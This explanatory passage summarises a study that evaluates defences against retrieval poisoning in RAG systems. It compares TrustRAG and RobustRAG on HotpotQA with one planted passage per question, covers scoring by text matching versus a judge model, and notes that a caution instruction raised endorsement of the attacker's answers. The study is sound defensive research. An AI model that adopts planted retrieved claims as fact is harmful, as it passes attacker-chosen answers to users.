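A defence can stop some attacks and cause new errors elsewhere. In October 2026, Dahal and Xiong proposed testing every question four times, with and without planted text and with and without the defence. If $P$ is the share of questions where the defence removes the attacker's answer and $J$ the share where it introduces that answer, the net benefit is

$$N = P - J$$

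In a test using Llama-3-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one planted text per question, an adapted version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it in 20 others, as measured by text matching. An adapted version of RobustRAG removed it from 15 and introduced it in 15. Counting only the prevented attacks would make either defence look partly successful. Comparing attack success rates before and after would correctly show no net change, but would hide how many answers had changed.

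Much of TrustRAG's apparent harm came from the scoring, though. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 of its changed cases. Sixteen of the 20 prevented attacks were genuine, but only six of the 20 new errors were. In the other 14, the answer mentioned the attacker's claim while questioning or rejecting it. The choice of scoring method changed the conclusion completely:

| Responses counted as successful attacks, of 100 | No defence | TrustRAG |
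|---|---|---|
| Response contains the attacker's answer | 60 | 60 |
| Judge model says the response endorses it | 35 | 11 |

RobustRAG's poor result may be partly due to its settings. The retriever returned only five passages, for which the default $\alpha$ of 0.2 gives a threshold of at most 1. If the adapted version kept that default, every keyword from a single planted passage would have passed the vote.

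A simpler defence, adding an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, raised the share of responses that endorsed the attacker's answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The paper doesn't establish why, but the instruction may have made the model rely on the most confidently worded passage.

The judge model isn't fully reliable either. It agreed with human reviewers on 64 of the 69 responses where it gave a definite verdict on endorsement, but it gave no definite verdict on another 26. It also couldn't determine whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to ordinary HotpotQA questions were correct, so the study doesn't show how much usefulness TrustRAG loses. A defence that answered every question vaguely would have an attack success rate near zero, even though vague answers are much of what the DEJA attacker wants.
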